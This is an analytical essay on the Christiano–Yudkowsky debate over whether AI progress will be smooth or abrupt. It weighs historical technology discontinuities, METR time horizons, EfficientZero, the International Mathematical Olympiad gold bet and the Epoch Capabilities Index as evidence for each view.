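Christiano said he had not handpicked his examples of smooth progress, because he and others had looked at every example they could find. He asked Yudkowsky to name any technology besides nuclear weapons that had the kind of sudden impact Yudkowsky expected from AI. By then, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) had searched for abrupt advances in 21 areas of technology, from pyramids to particle accelerators.

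The researchers asked the public for suggestions and searched for others themselves. For each technology they chose one or more measures, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and collected the historical records. They then compared each new record with the value expected from the earlier trend. If a measure had been rising by two units a year, and five years later a new record was 200 units higher, the advance equaled 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so it counted as a jump of 95 years.

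AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of them (53%) and one of a century or more in 15 (39%). Many of the trends were noisy or had few data points. If we count only the jumps that stood out clearly from the earlier trend, 16 trends (42%) had one of at least ten years and 12 (32%) had one of at least a century. These shares are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose cases that seemed likely to contain jumps. The shares also cover long histories, and clear jumps of a century or more occurred at an average rate of about 0.001 per trend per year, or about a 1% chance per decade.

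*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that clearly produced jumps equal to at least a century of progress at the previous rate. One was the invention of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, and the first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. The other events involved such things as an Egyptian pyramid, a bridge, a superconductor and a German gun that could shell Paris from 75 miles away. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought.

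But most of the ten did little at first. The *Great Eastern*, a ship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any before it, but it lost money for years and never filled its holds. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words. It still counted as a jump of about 2,000 years because the measure was the time to deliver a very short message, which took ships over a week. A ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

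AI Impacts also sorted the trends by whether they measured a feature or performance. A feature is something good that isn't the main purpose of the technology, such as the size of a ship, while a performance measure is close to that purpose.

| Kind of trend | Example | Trends | Jumped by 10 years or more | Jumped by 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | Size of ships | 16 | 13 | 11 |
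| Technical features | Brightness of artificial light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Performance of products | Cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Everything else | Books produced in a century | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The pattern fits Christiano's claim that jumps become rarer as the thing measured matters more. The single jumpy trend in the last row appears to be book production, where large steps are unsurprising because there is data only every 50 or 100 years. Nuclear weapons show the difference within one technology. AI Impacts found a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in power per weight but no clear improvement in power per dollar, although its evidence on cost was weak. Grace lists the other half of Christiano's claim, that money makes jumps rarer, among the questions she had not yet answered.

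Two of the ten events, nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles, are evidence against his view. Both mattered enormously, and both came from governments that were spending heavily on weapons. The first successful intercontinental missile test, in 1957, cut the shortest time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

Both also involved a threshold. An explosive chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, and an unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. Flight also had a threshold, so steady progress in range and speed caused a sudden change in the time it took to cross the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly that of a fast liner, and record airspeeds then rose fairly smoothly for decades. But no aeroplane could fly the Atlantic without stopping until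 1919. By then aeroplanes were so much faster than ships that the first nonstop flight put the record for crossing time about 350 years ahead of its previous trend.

Yudkowsky's threshold argument therefore has good precedents, even in well-funded fields. But some of them were predictable. Grace notes that anyone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aeroplane speeds could have forecast the missile jump.

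### Chess and Go in the survey

The survey covers two cases from AI, image recognition and chess, and neither jumped ten years ahead of its trend. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. When Christiano asked Yudkowsky to guess what a graph of chess strength would look like, Yudkowsky expected small upward jumps for Deep Blue and for DeepMind's programs, though he had no strong opinion. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that Grace found a point four years ahead of trend eye-catching. This doesn't quite refute Yudkowsky, because the ratings cover programs that people can run on ordinary computers, which excludes Deep Blue and AlphaZero.

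Chess had attracted far more development effort than Go, so Christiano would predict the contrast between them. But with only two games, the contrast could also be due to chance.

Go is missing from the survey, although AI Impacts had wanted to include it. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes the group's list of suggested projects, which describes Go programs, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important case to check. Whether Go shows a discontinuity under the survey's rule depends on which versions of AlphaGo count as data points. No single version was a ten-year jump, but if DeepMind had published nothing until AlphaGo Zero, the same progress would have been one jump of about 14 years.

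Go is a performance measure, because a Go program exists to win. Only two of the six trends of that kind jumped by a decade, so a jump of 14 years would be unusual but not unprecedented. Grace also found that 15 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of these at least one such change came at the same time as a jump. A jump is often the start of a faster trend, as AlphaGo's was at DeepMind, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

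### If AI research improved as AlphaZero did

Christiano conceded that if AI's ability to improve AI developed the way AlphaZero's play did, takeoff would be extremely fast. Yudkowsky could accept the same statement, so they disagree here about how likely AI research is to follow that path.

The fastest takeoff that Christiano found plausible works as follows. People double the quality of AI every year until AI systems can do the research faster than people can. The next doubling then takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. The total is

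6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

so in principle all the remaining doublings fit into a single year. In practice something would run out first. Christiano thought this unlikely because people and AI working together should be faster than AI alone for some time, which would spread the change over more years. He also said how it could go faster still. If AI research by AI were like Go, spending on it could rise from a few individuals to $10 billion from Google within a few years, just as it was starting to work.

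Automated AI research doesn't look neglected in 2026. OpenAI rates its own models on it, and Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its research and development that Claude leads. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, which looks as steep as anything in AlphaGo's history, but Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of development over the same period.

The two findings are compatible. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took people no time and the rest took as long as before, the same staff would finish in 74% of the time, or about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Doubling the pace this way would require Claude to lead half of the work, and matching the fivefold acceleration at Go would require 80%. The pace could rise more if Claude also does useful work that nobody would otherwise have done, or less if people spend a lot of time checking its work.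 Both men could expect no doubling at 26%, so its absence is weak evidence for either view.

The missing doubling does bear on Christiano's milestone for takeoff. He said takeoff would begin to show when AI makes people and AI together twice as good at further AI progress, after allowing for every real bottleneck. By that definition, it had not begun by August. Yudkowsky objected that a human gatekeeper might hold up the whole process, in which case a foom could happen without the doubling. Christiano replied that he would be wrong if that happened. He also thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI in AI research for unrelated reasons and then one day changed their minds.

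In 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the pace of AI research, and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be. He had a feeling that progress had been faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but couldn't say progress in what. Anthropic has to choose what to measure in its own work. It builds Claude, employs the people whose work it is counting, and decides what it means for Claude to lead a project. It benefits when customers think Claude is a capable researcher, and also when governments think development is under control, so it isn't obvious which way any bias would run.

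Epoch AI's index provides an outside check. Its best score has risen at a fairly steady rate since late 2024, which is consistent with Anthropic's view that the pace of progress has not yet doubled. But faster research affects the index only after it produces a better model, so an acceleration would show up months late.

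## Predictions and bets that could tell the two readings apart

In the 2021 conversations, Christiano complained mainly about how Yudkowsky used AlphaGo. Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprises people who think as Christiano does, but he struggled to name further results on which their forecasts differed. Christiano offered to bet on benchmark scores, the economic value of coding models, wages, robotics, or any other number Yudkowsky liked. He argued that if their methods gave the same answer to every question before very powerful AI arrives, neither could claim the better track record.

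Yudkowsky answered that he couldn't have said in 2015 that Go would break above trend. He expects some field to do so because somebody finds a faster method than anyone foresaw, but he doesn't know which field. To bet against Christiano in 2015, he would have needed to bet on many trends at once, because on any single trend both of them would probably have made the same forecast as a superforecaster.

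He also asked whether Christiano had argued before the match that AlphaGo would win because it was on trend. Christiano said he would have to search his old comments. Neither man could point to a successful forecast of the win, and Yudkowsky had lost money on AlphaGo. The result can still be evidence for a theory that makes surprises likely.

Christiano immediately accepted the idea of a portfolio and said they could bet on any count of how many things break upward from their trends. They never agreed on a list. Yudkowsky didn't think it was worth learning to beat superforecasters in one field after another just to prove a point.

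### Disagreements that come too late

They did disagree clearly about the last years before general AI. Yudkowsky named three events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within any four-year period, and somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model. He guessed that the $10 trillion model might be 20 times as likely if Christiano was right. Even $50 billion spent on a single AGI project should make an onlooker lean slightly towards Christiano.

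A bet on economic growth is hard to settle. Yudkowsky would win only if growth took off too fast to leave time for a four-year doubling of the economy, and Christiano found it unsatisfying that the bet would pay out just before the end.

One of Christiano's forecasts may be tested sooner. He did not expect an automated researcher that could do the machine learning experiments of 2020 without human input until world output had doubled within a four-year period. Claude already leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, though under human supervision, and the world economy is growing far too slowly to double in four years. If an AI starts doing such experiments alone while growth is still ordinary, the forecast will have been wrong.

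Christiano and Yudkowsky also tried to bet on what language models would need in order to grasp what was going on, which both thought GPT-3 didn't really do. Christiano expected larger models and perhaps a different training objective to be enough, while Yudkowsky expected it to take a big architectural innovation. Christiano listed possible changes, and Yudkowsky classified them as large or small. By that classification, developers were already making large changes more than once a year, so Christiano concluded that they must disagree about something else. The reasoning models released since 2024 changed mainly how developers train a model and how long it works on a problem. As far as outsiders can tell, that is closer to what Christiano expected, but nobody had agreed on what would count as evidence for either view.

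### The next sign in programming

In 2016, Yudkowsky publicly suggested a jump in programming as the next sign to watch for after Go. The best record for checking this comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

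| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the fifth from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the last from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). A METR correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%, so the rows are not perfectly comparable.

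The horizon grew about 200-fold in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, which is 7.7 doublings. METR's long-run rate for 2019 to 2025 was one doubling about every seven months. At that rate, 7.7 doublings would have taken 54 months, so programs got about a year and a half ahead of the older trend in three years. No single step in the table is close to a decade of progress. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 equaled about eight months of progress at the long-run rate.

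Time horizons have grown fairly steadily, but the growth has sped up. Extending the seven-month doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of about 3.3 hours a year later, but Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are about four months. In 2021 Cotra suggested counting strong upward breaks in trends as evidence for Yudkowsky's view. But she and Christiano cared most about breaks in what a model of a given size can do, and METR plots its horizons against time. Companies were also spending much more on each model, so faster growth over time doesn't show a jump in methods.

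METR's data therefore show no jump of the kind Yudkowsky described, but the evidence has two gaps. METR tested only a few models from before GPT-4, so a jump when language models first began to write useful code would be hard to see. METR also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so its data could not show the size of any jump after March 2026.

In 2021, Yudkowsky made a related forecast that the time between an AI first managing a narrow task and passing the best humans at it would keep getting shorter, as he thought it had from chess to Go. Christiano asked him to choose a field so they could bet, and agreed that AI would make this progress in years, not the decades that chess and Go programs needed to get from strong amateur to champion. The forecast has done well since, but it doesn't help decide between their views because both men expected faster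 progress.

### EfficientZero

On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky showed Christiano a paper that he thought might falsify Christiano's view. It described EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play on each. Yudkowsky thought work on this kind of program was the part of AI closest to AGI, and that DeepMind had put substantial effort into it.

EfficientZero is a modified version of DeepMind's MuZero. MuZero learns its predictions about a game only from rewards, likely outcomes and good moves. These amount to a handful of numbers at each step, which is not much to learn from in two hours of play. EfficientZero also predicts its own internal description of the next screen, and training compares that prediction with the description it forms once the screen arrives. This gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step.

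The paper reported average scores 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous record. Yudkowsky objected that such a ratio means little, and that the useful figure is how much more practice the old program would need to match the new scores. He first compared the 200 million frames he understood MuZero to have used with EfficientZero's 100,000, which would allow a gain of up to 2,000 times. The writer Gwern Branwen then estimated from a graph that the most comparable version of MuZero would need only about four times as much practice.

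Christiano did not think a fourfold gain challenged his view. He guessed that MuZero had improved twofold on the year before, and that the year before that had brought another fourfold gain. Two hours of Atari had never been a focus of MuZero, and a small academic group had held the record before EfficientZero. His argument about neglected problems allows for a jump on a benchmark that few people care about.

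Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view depends on the research that leads to general AI being in the mainstream. Christiano said something like that was essential. He expected the field that produces general AI to be far more crowded than language modelling was in 2021, and EfficientZero's niche was at least a thousand times more neglected than that. He said he would be really surprised if the Atari paper turned out to be crucial to making robots work. Yudkowsky could accept the fourfold figure and still expect general AI to come from a research area that nobody had pushed hard for two years.

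DeepMind published similar results almost immediately. One of its employees said that colleagues had tried the idea earlier, before they were interested in learning from little practice, and had found no benefit. On 26 November Christiano claimed credit because the gain had turned out much smaller than Yudkowsky first thought, DeepMind had not fallen behind, and it had not cared much about the measure. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and granted him "a Bayes point". He blamed himself for rushing to share exciting news without allowing for how often such news turns out to be exaggerated.

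He added that jerky progress looks slow nearly all the time, so he should expect Christiano to win a little in most weeks and to win back more himself every year or two. Suppose a jump has a 2% chance each week on his view and a 0.5% chance on Christiano's. A year with no jumps is then about 0.45 times as likely on his view as on Christiano's, and a year with exactly one jump is about 1.8 times as likely. One quiet result is weak evidence, but several quiet years would count heavily against his view.

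Holden Karnofsky, who ran a foundation that funds AI safety work, asked whether a fourfold gain could ever have falsified Christiano's view. Yudkowsky said no, because he had first thought the gain was between ten and a hundred times. He now imagined the end beginning when a laboratory publishes a technique that looks like a 20% improvement, and somebody uses it to make a system that learns continuously from experience, which had not worked at all before. In that case, the usual benchmarks might show nothing alarming in advance, so it is hard to see what benchmark result could count against his view.

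### The terms of the Olympiad bet

The one formal bet concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students write proofs for six problems over two days. Christiano had suggested forecasting how long AI would take to get from the level of a typical high-school student to an Olympiad medal. In a comment thread that November, Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if AI won gold in 2024. When somebody pointed out that Metaculus gave an existing version of the challenge about an 8% chance by 2025, Yudkowsky replied that his probability was at least 16%.

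Christiano first gave a 4% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). He then reviewed ten past contests and found that four correct solutions were sometimes enough for gold, and that a very good theorem-proving program might have won it in two of those years. In February 2022, he set out the final terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the contest had to win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, within the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability at 8% and treated Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%. Neither insisted on the original challenge's requirement that the AI be open source.

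Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. The hardest problem meant problem 6, or problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this.

Christiano said in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%. A silver or bronze medal, which he thought about 20% likely, would not change his mind. He said the test was weak because it depended mostly on his intuition about a field he had never worked in, with little investment and no trend to extrapolate, so it couldn't show much about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields.

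### What happened in July 2025

In July 2024 Google DeepMind reported that a system that had learned to write formal proofs by AlphaZero's method had reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved four problems, including Problem 6, which was algebra. It did not solve Problem 3, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule because it was combinatorics.

A year later OpenAI claimed gold with an experimental language model. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the announcement by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei. It said the model worked on the 2025 problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind announced gold two days later. Both systems solved five of the six problems and missed the last, a combinatorics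 problem. Each scored 35 points, the minimum for gold.

The result met the terms. Just before the contest, a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which appears from its wording to be Christiano's, set out the criteria for conceding. There had to be a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough problems fully correctly for gold. The proofs could be formal or in ordinary language, and the AI could write many as long as it chose one to submit. According to a comment under Christiano's post, the market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". However, Christiano won on the hardest problem, since no system had solved it in 2024 or 2025.

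### How much the bet was worth

Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so the win favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 2, or one bit of evidence. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84 in Christiano's favour, or about an eighth of a bit. Even if 16% was the correct probability, the expected evidence from the bet was only about 0.05 bits towards Yudkowsky (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13). The expected evidence was small because neither man thought a gold medal was likely.

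Other people made better forecasts than either of them. One commenter had put the chance of gold at 30%, and another reported betting the market down from 58% to 40% in early 2022. Someone who had given gold a 58% chance should gain 3.6 times as much credit as Yudkowsky. A commenter who leaned towards Yudkowsky thought most people working in deep learning would have put the chance above 16%, and Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy about the bet.

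The score is also evidence, which the bet did not count. In 2021 Christiano proposed a side bet on how well a winning AI would score. He gave it a 20% chance of solving all six problems, and guessed that Yudkowsky, who expects AI to quickly pass human level, would say 50% or more. Yudkowsky did not take up the offer. If Yudkowsky's figure was 50%, a score of five was 1.6 times as likely on Christiano's view as on Yudkowsky's, which cancels most of the factor of 2.

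| How to count the result | Likelihood ratio | 25% belief in Yudkowsky's reading becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The stated probabilities, 16% and 8% | 2 | 40% |
| Also counting five problems out of six | 1.25 | 29% |
| One commenter's discount, because neither man had thought about it for long | 1.05 | 26% |

Christiano accepted most of the commenter's objection and moved his advice about doubling Yudkowsky's weight into a footnote. His planned update on a hard takeoff, from 30% to 50%, would multiply the odds by 2.3. That seems too large for a bet that he thought gave little evidence about smooth progress.

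The way AI reached gold makes that update look even larger. In early 2022, OpenAI had a program that could solve two old Olympiad problems. Silver came in 2024 and gold in 2025, so progress looked fast but came in steps. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes OpenAI's statement that the winning system was a language model and part of its main work on general intelligence. The money and people behind it were therefore in the mainstream of the field, where Christiano expects important progress to happen. He was wrong about the date, which is mainly evidence about timelines. One commenter wrote in 2025 that they had lost track of which views of the world had led to the disagreement, and suggested that people had confused slow timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both.

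### Single tests and combined measures

The best AI scores on many benchmarks have recently risen from almost zero to almost full marks. On ARC-AGI-3, this happened within six months of its release. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, it took 14 months. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of problems.

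Over the same period, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose steadily, from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out to about 16 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year.

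A steady climb in ability can produce a sudden rise on one test. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem follows the Elo formula, with the problem as its opponent. Going from 5% to 95% then takes about 1,020 points. A program gaining 200 points a year, as Go programs did before AlphaGo, needs about five years, and one gaining 1,000 a year needs about one. If all the problems in a test are about equally hard, the score stays near zero for years, rises sharply, and then stays near 100%. Christiano said in 2021 that scores on hard problems would be flat for a while and rise later, and that forecasters should therefore measure performance across a range of difficulties.

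Both readings fit this pattern. Yudkowsky expected AI to pass through the human range on each task faster and faster, while Christiano expected a broad measure to rise smoothly, with many companies close together. An onlooker who thought the pattern equally likely under both views should not change their mind about which is right.

The index may also be smooth partly because of how Epoch AI builds it. It combines many tests, so a leap on one of them barely moves the total. Yudkowsky made this objection in 2021 to people who like smooth graphs, saying they can always find some industry and some measure that changes smoothly. He also predicted that somebody would fit a curve to events that included the last three years and say that everything had followed the trend.

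A trend published before the events is better protected against this. Epoch AI estimated the rate at 15 points a year from data up to December 2025. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, was 14. Extending the line would have worked well over those nine months, despite the leaps on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, and that is a small win for Christiano's way of forecasting.

The speed-up in 2024 counts somewhat the other way. The index had been rising by about 8 points a year. Between April 2024 and September 2026, the best models made more than four and a half years of progress at that rate, which put them about two years ahead of the old trend. That is a real acceleration in a crowded and well-funded field, but it is much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's lead of more than a decade, and models from several companies shared in it.

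Models keep reaching near-maximum scores on individual tests. Models from three companies are already close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3, so it can no longer show whether one of them is far ahead. Another leap from 5% to 95% on a new benchmark would fit both readings, as the earlier leaps did. A 45-point jump on the index by one company's model, equal to three years of progress at the current rate, would be much harder for Christiano to explain.
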